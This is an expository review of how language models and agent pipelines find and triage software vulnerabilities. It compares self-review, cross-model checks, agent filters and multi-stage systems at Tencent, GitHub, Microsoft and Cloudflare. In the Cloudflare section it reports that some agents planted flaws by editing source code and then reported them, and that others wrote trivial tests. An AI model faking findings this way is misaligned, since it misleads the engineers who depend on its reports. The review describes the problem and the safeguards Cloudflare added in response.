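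Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used 24 combinations of model and harness to look for security flaws in 150 files from a production system whose flaws were not public. Each model then reviewed its own findings in a new session, where it could read code but not run it. The instructions told it to trace the data through the code, describe a concrete attack, and name the specific protection whenever it rejected a finding. They also warned that models are biased towards seeing bugs.

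For 12 of the models, Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined the findings that this review had rejected. Of the 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected, 680 were real, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain. If ordinary bugs count as real, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

The loss was smaller than this suggests, because models often rejected a second report of a flaw they had already kept. If each defect is counted once per run, the 12 models kept 3,979 real defects and lost 455, or about 10%. Their published error rates imply that they also kept about 700 false findings. On these figures, the review kept more than half of the false findings and raised precision from about 78% to 85%. These estimates are rough because the rejected findings are counted as reports and the kept ones as distinct defects.

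Review did not improve precision for some models. Grok 4.6 rejected nine reports over two runs, and all nine were real. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected nine, of which six were real. These models had raised few false findings, so the review had little to remove. DeepSeek V4 Flash discarded 209 reports, 122 of them false, but lost about a fifth of the real defects it had found.

Galea Curmi and Wilde decided which findings were real by having a model from another family read the code and then running a proof of concept. No maintainer judged the full set. They acknowledge that a maintainer might accept some of the risks or might already have protections outside the code.

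### Bringing in a different model

In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) had three copies of DeepSeek-V3 examine each function and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, check their reports. The test used 262 short functions, about half of them vulnerable, from the Juliet suite, a set of artificial examples published by NIST. The checker raised precision from 52.6% to 62.9% without losing any real flaws.

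Those percentages correspond to 119 false alarms before the check and 78 after it. The first three agents had flagged 251 of the 262 functions, so the checker had many false alarms to remove. After the check, 60% of the harmless functions were still flagged. If only one function in 100 were vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision below 2%. Wang chose a checker from another model family to reduce shared errors, but didn't compare it with one from the same family.

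In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Different models find different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities across all their configurations. The best configuration found 60% of them in two runs, and 14% were found by only one model. This is a good reason to search with several models to improve recall, but it doesn't show that one model is good at spotting another's false alarms.

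Requiring models to agree can lower recall. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) had ten models vote on each function and counted it as vulnerable only if enough of them flagged it. Voting reduced false positives, but most of the models detected more vulnerabilities on their own than the group did. One subtle input-handling flaw, CVE-2009-0747, never received the six votes needed.

### Three coding agents as alert checkers

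Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, made a detailed comparison of agents that check a conventional analyser's alerts. They tested three coding agents:

- Aider normally answers in a single round, much like a chatbot.
- OpenHands works in a developer's environment, with an editor and a command line.
- SWE-agent searches and reads a repository step by step.

Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. For comparison, each model also judged the alerts using a single prompt that included the flagged file.

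The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a planted flaw and 1,325 are harmless. Four analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern) between them flagged 1,303 of the harmless programs, a false positive rate of 98.3%. One of these programs stores a user's text in a table under one key and a safe value under another, then runs a command that uses the safe value. CodeQL and Semgrep tracked the user's text into the table but didn't track which value came out, so they warned that an attacker could run commands.

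Xiong and Zhang also ran CodeQL on real Java projects with known vulnerabilities and randomly sampled 50 of its 3,426 alerts. They judged 19 to be real and 31 false, with one author doing most of the labelling. The table's counts for these projects are calculated from the published percentages, and the totals vary because the results leave out some runs.

| Model | Checker | Benchmark: harmless programs still flagged | Real projects: false alarms removed | Real projects: real flaws dismissed |
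|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single prompt | 23.0% | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Aider | 14.3% | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 14.9% | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 6.3% | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Single prompt | 11.2% | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Aider | 13.2% | 17 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | OpenHands | 15.8% | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
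| DeepSeek Chat | SWE-agent | 13.1% | 15 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | Single prompt | 20.4% | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-5 | Aider | 20.3% | 25 of 27 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 16.3% | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | 14.1% | 25 of 28 | 9 of 19 |

On the benchmark, SWE-agent with Claude removed the most false alarms. On the real projects, GPT-5 with OpenHands removed the most, 28 of 30 (93%), but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. Claude with OpenHands was more useful as a filter, raising precision from 38% to 63% and losing only 2 of the 19 real flaws. These samples are small, and a few different verdicts would change the ranking.

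An agent didn't always beat a single prompt. DeepSeek did best on the benchmark without an agent. Xiong and Zhang examined 145 harmless programs that DeepSeek had judged safe from a single prompt but reported as vulnerable with SWE-agent. The agent had often stopped checking the alert and looked for anything wrong with the program, such as a missing cookie setting or an error message that revealed too much.

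The average cost per alert ranged from $0.003 for Aider with DeepSeek to $0.19 for OpenHands with Claude.

### Which real flaws the agent dismissed

Xiong and Zhang then gave SWE-agent with Claude the benchmark's vulnerable programs. It wrongly dismissed 314 of the 1,411 it finished, or 22%.

In the filter formula given earlier, s is about 0.78 and f is about 0.06. The ratio is 12, so this filter is strong compared with the other checks. If 5% of a scanner's alerts were real, as in several of the controlled tests on live projects, the filter would raise precision to about 39%. Most of the remaining alerts would still be false, and the filter would have discarded about a fifth of the real flaws.

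| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four types account for about 290 of the 314 mistakes. The agent was very reliable when it could trace an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, but it did badly when the answer depended on a rule about good practice, such as which encryption methods are too weak to use. Xiong and Zhang found that it sometimes dismissed such alerts as mere advice or assumed a protection that did not exist.

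The benchmark uses a fixed definition of each flaw, which the agent was not given. Some maintainers might still agree with the agent, since a weak hash does no harm if nothing important depends on it. A team that cares about such flaws could let the agent filter injection alerts and send the rest to a person.

A further test used 50 CodeQL alerts about five C and C++ projects, with code from 10 to 12 months after Claude's training data ended. SWE-agent with Claude removed 21 of the 22 false alerts and dismissed only one of the 28 real ones. Claude with a single prompt removed 8 of the 22. It still removed only 8 when Xiong and Zhang put every file the agent had read into that prompt, so the agent's advantage came from investigating step by step.

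The alerts in this test were often about code quality. The agent got 14 more alerts wrong when it could not work in several steps, and 12 of those concerned variables that CodeQL had flagged as unused. To refute one of these, the agent only had to find a place where the program uses the variable. The result shows that an agent can check a factual claim about code it has never seen, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can recognise a vulnerability.

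### False alarms at Tencent

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested models on alarms from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent's own static analyser, BkCheck, scans each code change in the company's advertising business. A developer reviews every alarm, and a second person checks those that the developer considers false. Each review takes about 10 minutes, so each alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes of work.

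The dataset contained 433 alarms from September 2024 to June 2025 about null pointers, out-of-bounds memory access and division by zero. Of these, 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. Du and colleagues counted a bug as real whether or not an attacker could use it. They had removed many false alarms with incomplete code, and with these included, more than 90% of the alarms were false.

They compared six methods, each with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question three times and used the majority answer. The ranges below cover the four models.

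| Method | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed | Precision afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62–84% | 26–52% | 26–29% | 40–55% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 76–94% | 24–40% | 28–29% | 40–49% |
| Prompt with examples | 59–83% | 43–72% | 26–46% | 50–72% |
| Prompt describing the type of bug | 54–87% | 52–65% | 27–41% | 53–67% |
| LLM4SA | 65–86% | 84–96% | 63–85% | 86–92% |
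| LLM4PFA | 75–88% | 94–98% | 83–93% | 93–94% |

Precision was 24% before any filtering, and the basic prompt improved it very little. LLM4SA adds a large amount of the surrounding code to the prompt. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to work out the conditions under which a program could reach the reported bug, then has an agent check whether they can all be true at once. This is a much narrower question than whether the alarm is real.

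LLM4PFA with Claude kept 88% of the real bugs and removed 94% of the false alarms. If only 10% of the alarms were real, which is closer to what Tencent's reviewers face, the same filter would have a precision of about 62% instead of the 83% measured on this dataset.

Four of the researchers also helped develop LLM4PFA, so an independent test would be useful. The alarms may also have been easier than usual, because BkCheck mostly reports problems involving short pieces of code. When every method failed on an alarm, the function containing it was about 96 lines longer than the dataset's average.

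The methods took 2 to 110 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12 per alarm. Even the slowest was several times faster than a single round of human review. But no version of LLM4PFA reached the 90% recall that Du and colleagues say companies expect. They suggest using it for one of the two rounds of review and keeping a person for the other. The models' written explanations also cut the time a reviewer needed from about 10 minutes to 3.

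### GitHub's written criteria

GitHub Security Lab publishes taskflows, which are sequences of tasks for a model. It first used them to triage CodeQL alerts. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* attributes part of the taskflows' success to strict, well-defined instructions, which let people check at each stage whether the model had followed them.

The team then applied the same idea to open-ended audits, in three stages:

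1. The model divides a project into components and records what each is for, where outside input enters and what an ordinary user may do.
2. It suggests types of vulnerability that each component might have, without checking whether they exist.
3. In a new session, it audits each suggestion. It must give file names and line numbers, describe a realistic attack, and show that the attacker gains something the component doesn't already allow. The instructions also tell it that there may be no flaw at all.

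These requirements make a report easier to check because a reviewer can check each one separately, by opening the file, looking at the line and trying the attack. If the report only said that a web address was vulnerable, the reviewer would have to work out the argument first.

| Stage, for more than 40 projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,003 |
| Judged vulnerable by the model | 139 |
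| Left after removing duplicates | 91 |
| False positives, according to GitHub's reviewers | 20 (22%) |
| Real but low severity | 52 (57%) |
| Serious enough to report | 19 (21%) |

Precision was 78% counting every real issue and 21% counting only those worth reporting. Each of the 864 rejected suggestions was only an idea about where to look, so they aren't comparable with a scanner's false alarms. GitHub doesn't say whether its reviewers checked any of the rejected suggestions for real flaws, so the recall of the audit stage is unknown.

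All 20 false positives had sound evidence from the code, but something else prevented the attack, such as a protection in the browser or a second login check that the model had missed. GitHub later added a stage to filter out minor issues. It removed about half of them, but also a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that the team had thought worth reporting.

The audits were especially good at finding errors in access rules, which are hard to confirm automatically. In Outline, a program for sharing documents, someone with permission to edit a document could give a group they belonged to full control over it. The model found that the code checked for permission to edit when it should have required a stronger permission. GitHub's reviewers confirmed the flaw by exploiting it on a test system.

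### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Two models that agree on a finding may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false findings that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false findings. If their errors are unrelated, both would accept 4%, so the second model would cut the number of false findings that get through to a fifth. If the correlation is 0.39, both would accept about 10%, so the second model would only halve that number.

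*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine models' errors on about 1,000 test items. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is 2.2 for these nine. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

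Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from different families.

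Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

These correlations come from work outside security, but security tests show similar overlap. Xiong and Zhang identified 59 harmless programs that both OpenHands and SWE-agent had called vulnerable. At the error rates they report, unrelated errors would have produced at most about 30 such programs. But both agents ran on the same model and were therefore likely to share mistakes, so this doesn't measure how much the errors of different models overlap.

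A checker is even less independent if it reads the first model's argument. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gave models misleading evidence from a static analyser and asked them to judge the code. Verdicts moved towards "safe" in most of the models when the tool wrongly reported vulnerable code as safe, but moved slightly away from "vulnerable" when it raised a false alarm. A second model may therefore resist a false alarm quite well, but wrongly dismiss a real flaw because an earlier stage called the code safe.

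### Do 2026 models change this?

Zhao and colleagues found that plain coding agents could barely tell true reports from false ones, which supports the view that a model's judgement is too unreliable to use alone. Newer models still make many mistakes when they judge code without a harness designed for the task. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested several on 150 code samples, about half of them vulnerable. The false positive rate, in the standard sense, was 15% for Codex 5.3, 33% for GPT-5.4 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model flagged some of the same harmless samples. The paper promotes its authors' own security model, which scored best, so its choice of test should be treated with some caution. But even Codex 5.3's error rates would give a precision of only 5% on code where one sample in 100 was vulnerable.

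Models with a good harness have improved much more. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, between 5.5% and 34.5% of a model's security findings were false or unconfirmed after it had reviewed them itself. The share was 5.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same harness, it fell from 26.3% for an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 5.5% for a later one. The later version also found fewer real vulnerabilities, 50 per run instead of 69. Newer models did not always do better, however, as the share was 15.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 12.0% for the older Opus 4.8.

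The best 2026 models can produce findings that are mostly technically correct, and an agent with narrow instructions can remove most of a scanner's false alarms. These results weaken the claim that models read code too unreliably to be useful, but they don't make it safe to delete whatever a model rejects. The later DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest error rate of all, but when it reviewed its own findings, it discarded about 23% of the real defects it had found.

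Models have improved less at judging how much a flaw matters. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that the models usually overstated severity, according to maintainers' feedback. At GitHub, the reviewers set aside more than twice as many findings for being minor as for being false.

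## What do multi-stage pipelines achieve, and where are people still needed?

Many systems now check candidate vulnerabilities in several stages. They discard those in code that an attacker can't reach, have models argue about the rest, and run tests for the ones that remain. This can reduce thousands of candidates to a list that a security team could plausibly read. Developers usually publish how many candidates each stage removed, but seldom how many of those removals were correct.

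### OpenAnt, stage by stage

Korda and Evron (2026) give an unusually complete count in *OpenAnt*. They ran their open-source system on eight projects, including the cryptographic library OpenSSL, the publishing system WordPress, and two tools for automating tasks across online services, Flowise and n8n.

| Stage | What happens | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the code | Ordinary software extracts every function and records which functions call which | 64,132 |
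| Reachability | Ordinary software keeps the functions that outside input could reach | 2,281 |
| Exposure | Claude Sonnet 4 explores the code and keeps the functions that look exploitable | 586 |
| Detection | Claude Opus 4 looks for a security risk in each function | 376 |
| Attempted refutation | Claude Opus 4 tries to attack each function on paper | 190 |
| Dynamic testing | Claude Sonnet 4 writes an attack and runs it in a container | 144 |

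In the refutation stage, the model plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator password and no access to the server. It has to try several attacks and record where each one fails. It also rejects any flaw that harms only the attacker. Common reasons for rejection were that the program cleaned the input first, the attack required a login, or the browser blocked the attack.

The reachability filter removed 96% of the functions before anything had flagged them, so these weren't false alarms. The filter mainly saved money. The whole evaluation cost $1,461, or about $10 per reproduced finding, and Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost around $23,700 without the filter.

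Refutation removed 186 of the 376 actual findings (49%), more than any other step. Dynamic testing failed to reproduce another 46, but it contradicted at most 14 of them. In 24 of the other cases the result was inconclusive, and in 8 the test environment broke.

Refutation therefore probably removed the most false alarms, but Korda and Evron report no check of the 186 rejections, so their paper doesn't establish how many. The counts at each stage would be the same if 90% of the rejections were correct, which would mean the stage removed about 167 false alarms and 19 real flaws, or if only 60% were, which would mean about 112 false alarms and 74 real flaws.

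OpenAnt sends every function that reaches the detection stage on to refutation, including those that detection marked safe, so some of the 190 may be flaws that detection missed. If so, refutation rejected more than 186 of the flagged functions.

Korda and Evron also did not measure the effect of each stage separately. Their funnel shows only what each stage removed after the earlier ones had finished. Without the refutation stage, for example, the tests might have caught many of the same false alarms. To find out, they would have had to run OpenAnt with one stage switched off and compare the results, as vEcho's developers did with its tools and memory.

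### How strong is OpenAnt's final proof?

Korda and Evron treat the 144 reproduced findings as a lower bound on how often refutation was right, which holds only if the tests are sound. In OpenAnt, a model writes the test, and the container that runs it reports whether the attack worked. Zhao and colleagues' plain coding agents also judged their own tests, and the agents accepted nearly every report, true or false. OpenAnt's refutation stage should leave fewer false reports for the tests to confirm, but a test that reports its own success is weaker evidence than one whose result is checked separately.

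Results also varied a lot between projects. In OpenSSL, 3 of 28 flagged functions survived refutation, compared with 20 of 67 in WordPress and 85 of 129 in Flowise. Flowise and n8n together accounted for 147 of the 190 surviving findings.

Korda and Evron attribute this to the complexity of software that lets users run their own workflows. Such software may well contain more flaws, but it also intentionally does many things that would be flaws in other software. For example, one of the most common types of finding was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact other machines. A workflow tool contacts other machines whenever a user asks it to, so a successful test may demonstrate an intended feature. Maintainers could have determined which findings were real flaws, but the paper doesn't include their verdicts.

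### MDASH and its planted flaws

Microsoft introduced a larger pipeline, codenamed MDASH, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes its five stages. The system first maps the code and the ways an attacker could approach it. More than 100 specialised agents then scan for flaws, a second group of agents debates each finding, and the system merges duplicates. Finally, it tries to build an input that triggers the flaw, where the type of flaw allows it.

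The debate imitates an argument between a researcher and a maintainer. One agent defends the software as its developer would, for example by pointing out that the behaviour is documented. Another argues that the problem has security consequences and is worth fixing. Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that the agents settle disagreements by majority vote. Disputed findings stay in the pipeline with a lower confidence rating, so later stages examine them more closely. A developer agent might have caught the three false positives in curl's Mythos report, but Microsoft does not compare results with and without the debate.

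To test MDASH on code that no model could have seen in training, Microsoft used StorageDrive, an unpublished device driver that it gives to job applicants. Engineers had planted 21 flaws in it. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

This is a strong result for recall but weaker evidence about precision. It comes from a single run on one small target with a high density of flaws, which makes any scanner's findings more likely to be correct. Even a tool with a false discovery rate of 10% would get 21 findings right in a row about one time in nine.

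Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that Microsoft had since confirmed. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in `clfs.sys`, which manages log files, and all 7 in `tcpip.sys`, which handles network traffic. Microsoft credits part of the `clfs.sys` result to an add-on it had written for that component, which can build a valid log file.

The specialised agents are based on a study of past CVEs and their fixes. Microsoft doesn't say whether the study excluded the flaws used in this test, so some agents may have been designed around them. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

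The launch also coincided with fixes for 16 Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, that Microsoft's engineers had found with MDASH. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that the company published neither a false positive rate nor the number of candidates behind those 16. The share of candidates that were real would be at least 80% if engineers had reviewed 20, but could be as low as 1% if they had reviewed 1,600.

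### What a CyberGym score measures

Microsoft's best-known figure for MDASH is its score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. In the version Microsoft used, the system receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. MDASH scored 88.45% at launch. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that a later version of MDASH scored 96.5%. That score counts any crash as a success, even if it was caused by a flaw other than the one described.

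CyberGym therefore measures how well a system reproduces known flaws. Every task contains a real vulnerability and false alarms carry no penalty, so the score doesn't reflect how often a system raises them. It also doesn't measure recall in ordinary use, because a scanner normally has no description of the flaw to start from.

The failures are more informative, because Microsoft traced each of the 52 missed tasks to a stage.

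| Stage that failed | Tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 8 | The agents didn't find the intended flaw |
| Debate | 10 | The agents rejected a real flaw as a false positive |
| Proof | 34 | The system couldn't build a working input |

In 44 of the 52 cases, MDASH found the right flaw and then lost it in a later check. That is a small share of 1,507 tasks, far less than the roughly one-third of true reports that Zhao and colleagues' system failed to demonstrate. But CyberGym's flaws come from fuzzing, so an input that triggers each one already exists. Microsoft says proving flaws is also the main bottleneck on real software. Some inputs, such as fonts and video files, must follow a complicated format before the program reads far enough to reach the flaw.

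One of the ten wrongly rejected flaws shows how much a stage depends on the one before it. The scanning agents had correctly identified a use-after-free, but they described it as a risk that would arise if some clean-up code released the memory. The debating agents found no such code and rejected the report. When Microsoft repeated the scan with GPT-5.5, the new report cited the line that released the memory, so the debating agents had a specific claim to check. Replacing the model upstream of a filter can therefore change the filter's error rates.

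Microsoft used the same models in the versions that scored 88.45% and 96.5%, so the improvement came from changes to the pipeline. Most of the improvement came from the early stages, which became better at identifying where untrusted input enters a program. But the engineers had used CyberGym results to guide the changes, so the gain might be smaller on other code.

Microsoft has since reported results on a newer benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, that tests discovery. Its security model MAI Cyber 2 Flash completed 92.3% of 813 tasks, after Microsoft excluded another 92 that overlapped with the model's training data (TrustList, *MAI Cyber 2 Flash*, 2026). This is again a success rate on tasks, so it doesn't measure what share of the model's reports were correct.

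### Ninety-nine reports for six projects

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried MDASH on other people's software in a pilot they described in November 2026. The pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

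A Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a pipeline in which Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the initial scan and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project on average.

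If that means two days of one person's work, the team spent about 96 hours on all six projects, or roughly an hour for each report it sent. People can't have examined thousands of raw findings closely in that time, because even 2,000 would have left less than three minutes for each. Software, or a quick look at the titles, must have removed most of them first. If all seven researchers spent two days on each project, they would have had about 20 minutes for each of 2,000 findings, which is still little time to check code that most of them hadn't written.

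By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes. If maintainers fix only genuine defects, precision was at least 56%. Some of the other 44 reports may be waiting for a fix, and maintainers may have rejected others. 商傳媒 doesn't report the number of rejections or how many of the 55 fixed flaws the maintainers considered vulnerabilities rather than ordinary bugs.

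Still, the pilot's 56% fix rate is high compared with the 12% of reports listed as patched on Anthropic's dashboard two weeks earlier. The pilot was much smaller and its reports came with proposed fixes, both of which make a fast response easier. The six projects had also received money from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most.

The maintainers' comments suggest that the fixes mattered as much as the checks. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could begin, and that the pilot's reports made this much more efficient.

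### Two models at Cloudflare

Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas explain in *Build your own vulnerability harness* that Cloudflare searches its own code with one model and checks each finding with another that was trained differently. The company can replace either model when a better one appears.

The first system maps a repository, uses agents to look for particular kinds of attack, and has a separate agent try to disprove their findings. This validating agent can't report findings of its own. Any findings it doesn't disprove go to a second system, where the other model looks for duplicates and judges whether each flaw matters in production.

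| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the first system | 20,799 |
| Survived its validation | about 12,057 |
| Total in the second system, with findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

Duplicates were by far the largest group that the second system removed. It set aside only 14% of the 8,399 distinct findings for other reasons. The approximately 8,700 candidates that the first system removed weren't all false alarms, because some were duplicates or findings that somebody would have to reproduce by hand.

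The 7,245 findings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities either. They include configuration errors and flaws that nobody could exploit from the internet. Jones and colleagues don't report how many the engineering teams accepted, or compare this arrangement with one that uses the same model throughout, so we can't tell from the counts whether using a different model helped.

The share of candidates rejected at the first validation step fell from 40% to 11%. Jones and colleagues attribute the drop to better background information for the searching agents. That is plausible, but the rate would also fall if the validating agent had become more lenient.

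Cloudflare found that some agents cheated by editing the source code so that an attack would work, then reporting the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that proved something obvious, such as that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now requires an agent to identify the attacker and the security boundary the attack crosses before reporting a flaw. The agent's test must run on the original code, and ordinary software checks that the files named in the report exist. Cloudflare treats any finding without a working test as fake.

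This rule must discard some real flaws, but Jones and colleagues decline to estimate how many. Repeated runs keep finding new flaws. With the simple instructions Cloudflare started with, a single run found only about half of what several runs found together.

### What does it cost to check everything?

Without filters like these, people's time costs far more than the model does. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer and a co-author of its account, described the same problem in remarks reported by CyberScoop. He said triage was always among the hardest parts of the work and AI scanners have "made it worse".

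The Contrast Security example that Stenberg quotes, a $315 scan with 3,560 findings, puts a price on this. The tool rated about 1,000 of them high severity. Contrast Security assumed that an engineer who costs $72 an hour would need half an hour for each finding:

3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160

The arithmetic is right, and 1,780 hours is nearly a year of full-time work. But this is a vendor's estimate, based on multiplication and not on a record of actual reviews. Contrast sells an alternative and uses similar sums in its marketing to argue that companies need evidence from running software. It also concedes that many of the findings weren't worth triaging. Reviewing only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000. At the 10 minutes per review that Du and colleagues reported for Tencent, reviewing all 3,560 would cost about $43,000.

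Tenable, another security vendor, similarly says in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that budgets should include the cost of validating findings as well as model fees.

The cost per real vulnerability is the cost of a review divided by precision, the share of findings that are real. At $36 per review, that is $720 if 5% are real and $72 if half are.

An automatic filter can therefore save a lot of money even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of the 3,560 findings, or 178, are real, and a filter keeps 78% of real findings and 6% of false ones, as Xiong and Zhang's best agent did on their benchmark. Reviewing the remaining 342 or so findings would cost roughly $12,300, and running the model would add at most a few hundred dollars. The company would save about $115,000 but lose 39 real vulnerabilities. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious those 39 are, which nobody would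 know without reviewing the rejected findings.

### Decisions that people still make

Somebody has to write a threat model, which describes the attackers a program should resist. Korda and Evron fixed theirs in advance for every project. It assumes an attacker with a browser, which suits WordPress better than OpenSSL, where the attacker might instead control the server at the other end of a connection. At Cloudflare, an agent now writes a threat model for each repository and can create new categories of attack to look for. MDASH also drafts its own, partly from the code's change history.

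Agents have therefore taken over much of the drafting, but neither company has published a comparison of these drafts with what the software's developers would have written. For an independent project, an agent also can't determine what the developers would write by reading more code. For example, curl raised its threshold for minor flaws through a change in policy, not code.

Cloudflare has also automated part of the severity assessment. Its judging agent searches the company's wiki, tickets and configuration to work out whether the flawed code runs in production and whether an attacker could reach it. This is easier for a company that scans its own services than for the maintainers of a library, who don't know how thousands of users have set it up.

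Microsoft wants MDASH to estimate a flaw's severity by building a working attack, which Kim distinguishes from just crashing the program. A failed attempt may reflect the model's limited skill rather than the flaw's severity, as with Opus 4.6 and the Firefox flaws. Kim adds that agents still struggle with some types of flaw, including departures from a formal specification and information leaks through timing or other side effects.

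Cloudflare's repair agent adapts a proposed patch to the repository's style and runs a test that must fail before the patch is applied and pass afterward. A person then reviews the change, which the agent can't merge itself. Jones and colleagues say that a model left to patch freely will fix a security flaw while breaking an unrelated feature.

By one estimate, the automated work on a typical repository of 30,000 lines takes about 14 hours, from the first scan to proposed fixes for 80 flaws. The urgent fixes then take five days to reach production, and the rest take 15 to 20.

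Automation has gone further in deciding whether to send a report. Microsoft's researchers checked all 99 reports in the pilot, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers still decide what to accept and publish.

Maintainers' capacity limits what even a well-staffed programme can achieve. A public tally by Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them (23%). Another 1,357 are listed as "reported + confirmed", but the total includes reports that reviewers closed during triage, so that category can't be read as a count of real bugs.

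Elastic, which makes search software, has gone furthest towards automating the triage of incoming reports. Its bug bounty received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its triage system analyses each report in eight stages, has a separate reviewer challenge the conclusions and, where needed, tries to reproduce the flaw. The system costs about $2 per report and agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports whose outcome was already known.

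This is the most direct evidence that a model can judge reports in a maintainer's place, but agreement is a measure of accuracy, so it has the weakness described at the start. If 85% of the 764 reports were invalid, a system that rejected everything would have matched the engineers just as often. Elastic also tuned its rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, which may have included the 764, so the system could do worse on new ones. At a 15% disagreement rate, it would have differed from the engineers on about 200 of the reports from those six months, and someone would still have to find out which ones.

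Agents also depend on people to supply parts of their test environments. When one of Cloudflare's agents lacks something it needs, such as a virtual machine or a configuration file, it adds a request to a shared list, and the system repeats the task once someone has supplied the missing item. Across 128 repositories, the agents made 25,472 such requests. One agent needed a FreeBSD machine to confirm its finding.
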